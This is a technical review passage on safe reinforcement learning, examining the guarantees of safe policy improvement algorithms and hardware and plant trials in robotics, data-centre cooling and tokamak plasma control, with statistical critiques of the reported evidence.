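Many machines already run under a policy that people trust. Safe policy improvement uses data from that policy to find a better one, and guarantees with high probability that the new policy is not much worse. The two policies are usually compared by average return, so the new one may crash as often as the old one, or more often if it gains enough reward elsewhere. The guarantee applies directly to crashes only if the return measures crashes alone.

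One algorithm, SPIBB, changes the old policy only for actions that occur often enough in the data. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, calculated how often that is for a small problem in which a boat drifts towards a waterfall. It has 25 states and five actions, and the old policy scores 29.5. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the new policy loses no more than 8 points, the formula requires about 2.1 million examples of an action in a given state. (The paper gives 1,832,114, which is the result for 5% confidence.)

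Soft-SPIBB, a 2019 algorithm, allows small policy changes everywhere and larger ones where there are more data. Scholl and colleagues showed that its safety proof relies on an assumption that does not hold in general. The proof assumes that uncertainty does not grow too quickly from one step to the next. The average uncertainty about the next state and action must be less than 1/γ times the current uncertainty, where γ is the discount factor.

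In a simple counterexample, one state leads at random to one of n others. The error in an estimate shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of visits. If the agent has visited the first state 10,000 times and each of 100 successors 100 times, its uncertainty about each successor is ten times its uncertainty about the first state. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a ratio of only 1.05, so even two successors violate it. In randomly generated problems with discount factors above 0.6, the researchers found no combination of policy and data for which the assumption held throughout.

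They repaired the algorithm by adding a requirement. In every state, the new policy must favour actions that, according to the data, did at least as well on average under the old policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is then at most

εG/(1 − γ),

where ε limits the size of the change and G is the largest possible return. For the boat, ε = 0.01 and G = 40 give a maximum loss of 8. The bound held in all 10,000 test runs, and with a million steps of data, the worst 1% of runs averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with a tighter statistical inequality. The best possible score is 43.1. The theorem also needs independent samples of the return, which overlapping parts of one long run do not provide.

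Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, extend safe policy improvement to agents that keep learning with a neural-network model. To guard against model exploitation, Deep SPI's theory limits how much the probability of each action can change in one update. Its main theorem guarantees that

real improvement ≥ improvement predicted by the model − ζ,

where ζ depends on the model's average error on data from the old policy. An average is much easier to measure than the worst-case error that other proofs need.

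The conditions are strict, because no action's probability may rise by a factor of 1/γ or more. With γ = 0.99, the probability of an action that the old policy chose 20% of the time can rise only to about 20.2%. The allowance ζ can also be large. If episodes last 100 steps on average and probabilities rise by at most 0.5%, ζ is about 30 even for a model with perfect transitions and an average reward error of 0.001. For comparison, the highest possible discounted return is 100 if rewards are at most 1 per step.

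The practical algorithm uses a penalty that removes the incentive for changes beyond the limit, as in the standard algorithm PPO, but it does not enforce the limit. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, it scored higher overall than PPO and an earlier model-based method, and its model predicted transitions more accurately. The theorem concerns whether an update makes the policy worse, but the researchers did not report how often this happened. A variant that trained its policy in imagined rollouts, the case the theorem was meant for, had a lower median score than the other methods.

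Limiting the change in each action's probability also lets an engineer apply a test result to a new policy without a model. If no probability rises by more than a factor of 1.01, a sequence of 100 actions becomes at most 1.01¹⁰⁰, or 2.7, times as likely. A 1% bound on the old policy's failure rate in 100-step episodes therefore becomes a 2.7% bound for the new policy. After ten such updates, the factor is about 21,000, so the engineer has to test again.

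## Experiments on robots and records from operating plants

Tests on physical machines include real delays, friction and sensor noise, so their results don't depend on a simulator's accuracy. But they are slow and expensive, so researchers run far fewer than a tight statistical bound requires. Records from operating plants cover longer periods, usually with other safeguards running alongside the learned controller.

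### Learning on a real race car

Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind an obstacle made of tyres. A motion-capture system tracked the car, and the controller sent a new command 60 times a second. Both the measurements and the commands arrived late, so the latest measurement was not enough to predict the car's motion. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, for example, three earlier commands have yet to take effect when the controller chooses the next one. The agent therefore received a window of five time steps, each with seven numbers for the car's state and two for the command, for a total of 45 numbers.

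A Gaussian process works poorly with so many inputs, so the researchers used an ensemble of five neural networks. The SBSRL theorem does not cover such an ensemble. The researchers first ran a safe but mediocre policy on the real car for 25,000 steps, or about seven minutes, to give the networks a reasonable starting point.

The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so hitting a tyre at 2 m/s incurs four times the cost of hitting it at 1 m/s. A policy counted as "safe" in this trial if it stayed within a budget of 15, which allowed light contact but not hard collisions.

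Vignola and colleagues ran 75 episodes with each of three random seeds. SBSRL earned more reward than the starting policy and stayed within the budget throughout. A second version started from the same data and networks but applied the constraint only to the mean of the ensemble's cost estimates, and had higher collision costs during training. The two versions differed only in their pessimism, so this trial on a machine with real delays supports the simulated results.

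With only three training runs, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that would exceed the budget is 63%, even if none of the three does. The researchers also report costs averaged over the seeds, so an average of 12 could come from individual costs of 3, 3 and 30.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER in a similar set-up, with three tyres in front of the goal and five seeds. The safe prior policy was trained in a physics simulator. After training on the real car, SOOPER earned about twice as much reward as the prior policy, and it met the cost constraint throughout. In another trial, also with five seeds, the prior policy was learned from 25,000 steps of real driving collected by the simulator-trained policy. SOOPER again improved on the prior policy and met the constraint.

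These trials also used an ensemble, which SOOPER's theorem does not cover. Wendl and colleagues report no competing method on the real car, so the trials show that SOOPER can work there but not that it is safer than an alternative. It is also unclear how much of the safety came from the learned policy, because they report only reward and cost for the real car, not how often the prior policy took over. In simulation, they counted these takeovers and found that the number fell during training.

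### A humanoid and a drone

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone using RSGF-RL, a model-free algorithm. All training took place in simulators, and the real robots ran only the finished policies, so the hardware tests did not measure safety during learning.

Each update changes the policy's weights by an amount proportional to a vector ξ. The algorithm picks the ξ closest to the direction that improves reward fastest, subject to

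αV + ∇V · ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

where V is the estimated constraint violation, ∇V is its gradient, and α and β are positive constants. If the policy violates the constraint, V is positive and the update has to reduce it. If V is well below zero, the update has more freedom to pursue reward.

The safety theorem states that, with high probability, the violation stays below a small margin throughout training if the initial policy is safe. The margin depends on the bias in the estimates and on the number of simulated episodes per update. For a policy with d weights, the theorem requires at least

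2dB² ln(4d/δ)/ε²

episodes per update, where B limits the size of each gradient estimate, ε is the permitted sampling error, and δ is the failure probability per update. With 100,000 weights, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, a 95% guarantee over 1,000 updates takes about 460 million episodes for every update.

Mestres and colleagues say that their experiments did not meet this condition or the limit on step size. They also have no tight bound on the bias, and they describe the probabilistic guarantees as loose compared with the safety achieved in practice. The guarantees are loose partly because the researchers constrained a discounted cost, which only approximately implies a constraint on the probability of a violation. They chose this cost because they found that constraining the probability directly tended to stall learning. In a 500-step episode with a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a target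 failure probability of 5% becomes a guaranteed limit of about 150%, which rules nothing out because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Even a tight bound would apply to the simulator in which the policy trained, not to the physical robot.

When the humanoid learned to walk in simulation, RSGF-RL violated the safety limits in far fewer episodes than ordinary PPO and eventually earned a comparable reward. The limits included a minimum height of 0.67 m for the robot's base and a maximum sideways tilt of about 20°. On a squatting task, PPO with a safety penalty did about as well as RSGF-RL, but only with a suitable penalty weight, and the right weight varied greatly between tasks.

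On hardware, the humanoid squatted and crawled within its height limits, and the drone avoided two approaching obstacles without leaving its arena. To prepare the policies for this change, the simulated training had randomised friction, sensor errors and command delays. These demonstrations show that the policies can transfer to a real robot. The violation rates that Mestres and colleagues report come from simulation, so they do not bound failures in the real world.

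### Data-centre cooling

A cooling failure can damage servers. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) let a model-based agent control the fans and water valves of the air-handling units on a large Google server floor. The existing controllers each regulated one unit, and engineers had tuned them by hand.

The agent began with a model that predicted no change in temperature or pressure, whatever the agent did. For three hours, it changed each fan speed and valve position at random in small steps. It kept every setting within a range based on past operation and limited how far the setting could move in 30 seconds. It fitted a linear model to the results to predict temperatures and air pressures from the last five time steps. It then planned with this model, carried out the first action of the plan, and planned again 30 seconds later.

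The strict limits applied only to the fans and valves. The planner's objective penalized missing the temperature and pressure targets but did not forbid it, and the planner had no penalty for model uncertainty. Safety during exploration therefore came mainly from the engineers' knowledge of which settings were harmless. This works because a server floor warms up gradually, but it would not protect a robot that can fall within a second of a bad command.

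The three hours of exploration were more useful than a week of ordinary operating records, which contained 56 times as much data. The old controllers had kept conditions so steady that their records contained little information about the effects of other settings. In tests of about a day each, the controller trained on the week of records strayed from its targets more often than the one trained on the exploration data, and it cost more to run under comparable conditions.

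Lazic and colleagues also compared one day of learned control with a week under the old controllers. They included only periods when conditions were close to target, about 74% of the data in each case, and grouped them by server load and by water temperature, which depends on the weather. The costs below are in the algorithm's own units.

| Cooling water | Server load | Old controllers | Learned controller |
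|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 95.3 | 106.4 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 107.9 | 104.9 |
| Up to 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 |
| All | All | 142.2 | 116.7 |

The learned controller cut costs by 6% overall, but it was not cheaper when the water was cool and the load low. A version that directly controlled the air temperature in front of the servers saved about 9%. The researchers say a precise figure needs longer experiments. A single day is also too short to test the controller in a heatwave or during a chiller breakdown, when a mistake would matter most.

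*Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a separate Google system with a longer record. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how much energy possible actions would use, and the system chooses the one with the lowest predicted use among those that meet its safety constraints. An earlier version only made recommendations, which operators reviewed and carried out themselves.

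The new version acted directly, with several safeguards. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against the operators' list of constraints. The local control system then checked each instruction against its own limits. Operators could end AI control at any time, returning the plant to its conventional rules. They also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for reliability. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% to about 30%.

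The savings did not carry over fully to other buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports live trials that DeepMind and Google ran at two sites with the building-systems company Trane. The trials cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The paper lists evaluation, learning from recorded data and meeting constraints among the main difficulties.

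More recent work in this area still treats live control as a late step. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes adding safety rules in simulation, testing with real control hardware, and then running the agent in "shadow mode", where it receives live data and logs its decisions while the existing controller runs the plant. This carries no risk, but it cannot show how the plant would have responded to the agent's actions. A review, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), finds that researchers rarely connect a prediction's accuracy to the energy it actually saves.

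### Tokamak control

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine a hot plasma for nuclear fusion. In a tearing instability, the field lines break and the plasma can escape. The resulting disruption releases large amounts of energy into the machine. Experiments are short pulses, called shots, and machine time is scarce, so an agent can't learn by causing disruptions.

*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024) describes a controller tested on DIII-D, the largest magnetic fusion facility in the United States. Seo et al. trained it by reinforcement learning inside a learned model of the plasma. On DIII-D, the controller kept the predicted likelihood of tearing below a set threshold, even under unfavourable conditions, while the plasma stayed in a high-performance state. According to GlobalSpec's *Taming tokamak plasma with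 AI*, it could forecast tearing up to 300 milliseconds ahead. Existing methods suppress the instability only after it has formed, according to the US Department of Energy's *AI Tackles Disruptive Tearing Instability in Fusion Plasma*.

This is strong evidence that a learned model can predict a failure early enough for a real controller to act. However, the threshold applies to the model's estimate of the risk. If the model predicts a 10% chance of tearing in conditions where tearing occurs half the time, a controller can stay below a 20% threshold and still lose many plasmas. For the threshold to bound the failure rate, researchers would have to check the predictions against outcomes under the conditions the controller creates.

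Other DIII-D experiments gave the learned component a smaller role. In *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025), a learned model takes 0.6 milliseconds to predict the risk of tearing, and its prediction affects when and where to intervene. A conventional algorithm based on established physics then calculates the angle of the mirrors that direct microwave heating into the plasma.

*Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) combines a neural dynamics model with a Gaussian process to choose settings before each shot. Four of eight shots avoided tearing, compared with 23% of earlier shots in the same configuration. The paper describes this as an improvement of more than 117%. If the method made no difference, at least four of eight shots would still avoid tearing about 9% of the time. The method cannot respond to unexpected changes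 during a shot.

Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, give an unusually complete account of their failures. They studied the end of a shot, when operators reduce the plasma current and the plasma often approaches several stability limits. Their dynamics model combined physics equations with neural networks and learned from 311 shots, only five of them in the relevant high-performance range. A reinforcement learning algorithm then used the model to design a sequence of settings that respected four limits the researchers had chosen. People entered the sequence into the ordinary control system by hand, so the learned policy never controlled the machine in real time.

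The experiment took nine shots. The first reached its targets before disrupting, but it tracked the intended plasma shape badly because of an old software fault, which the team spent the next two shots fixing. The fourth disrupted because a small error in the plasma's position made it unstable, a danger the model had not captured. The machine survived, so the researchers could correct the problem by adding random position errors to the simulated training. Later shots had similar errors but did not lose stability in the same way.

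The last five shots all ended at low current and energy. Two of these used a current about 20% higher than in any comparable shot in the data, which shows that the model could extrapolate slightly. But five successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, and the researchers retrained the model between some of the shots. The improvement in stored energy is statistically significant with or without the two shots spent on the software fault, but the improvement in current is significant only without them (p = 0.024, compared with 0.12 when they are included). Wang and colleagues urge caution because the sample is small and conditions in a tokamak drift, for instance with the state of its walls.

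A modest change in conditions can also make an earlier record obsolete. Wang and colleagues cite the Joint European Torus, where raising the plasma current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the share of shots that disrupted from about 20% to about 50%.

By November 2026, researchers had also tried learned controllers for whole temperature and rotation profiles. In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble of 25 networks on about 16,000 DIII-D shots, or roughly 20 hours of plasma. They then trained a policy on rollouts simulated by the ensemble and ran it on the real machine. The recorded data were smooth reconstructions made after each shot, whereas the live controller receives fast, noisy estimates, a mismatch that simulations often omit. The team therefore trained another network to convert the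 smooth data into realistic live signals, and used these to train the policy.

Each imagined rollout used one of the 25 networks, chosen at random, and the reward included no penalty for uncertainty. If only one network predicted a disaster, that prediction would affect only 4% of the rollouts. The live tests showed that the controller was feasible under difficult actuator conditions, but they do not measure how well it avoids instabilities, because its task was to follow target profiles.

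*From Forecasting to Feedback* (Shi, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's accuracy on recorded shots may not predict how a controller trained in that model will behave, because feedback can amplify the model's errors. Some recent controllers have not yet run on a real machine. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) reports good control despite biased measurements and altered physics, but only in simulation.

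### Safeguards and unpublished failures

When several safeguards protect a plant, a record without incidents is only weak evidence that the learned controller is safe. Suppose the controller proposes a dangerous action on one day in 100, and independent checks stop 99% of such actions. A dangerous action then gets through about once in 10,000 days, and the plant has a 96% chance of a year without an incident. If the controller proposed dangerous actions ten times as often, the chance would still be 69%, so one year without an incident is little help in telling the two controllers apart.

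A log of blocked actions would easily distinguish the two controllers, with about four entries in a year for one and 36 for the other. Gasparik and colleagues report energy savings but not how many actions their checks blocked. Switching off the safeguards would be the most direct way to measure the learner's contribution, as researchers did with SBSRL's pessimism on the race car. They could do so because hitting a tyre did little harm, but the operator of a data centre or a tokamak can't risk running without safeguards.

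Unpublished results also distort the evidence. A controller that fails in 20% of trials has a 33% chance of completing five trials without a failure. If twelve teams each test such a controller and only those without a failure publish, about four papers will appear, with 20 successful trials in total. Pooling those trials would give an upper bound of 13.9% on the failure rate, well below the true 20%. Nobody knows how many unsuccessful hardware trials of safe learning have gone unpublished. Registering trials in advance and reporting every run, as Wang and colleagues did with their nine shots, would make the published counts easier to interpret.
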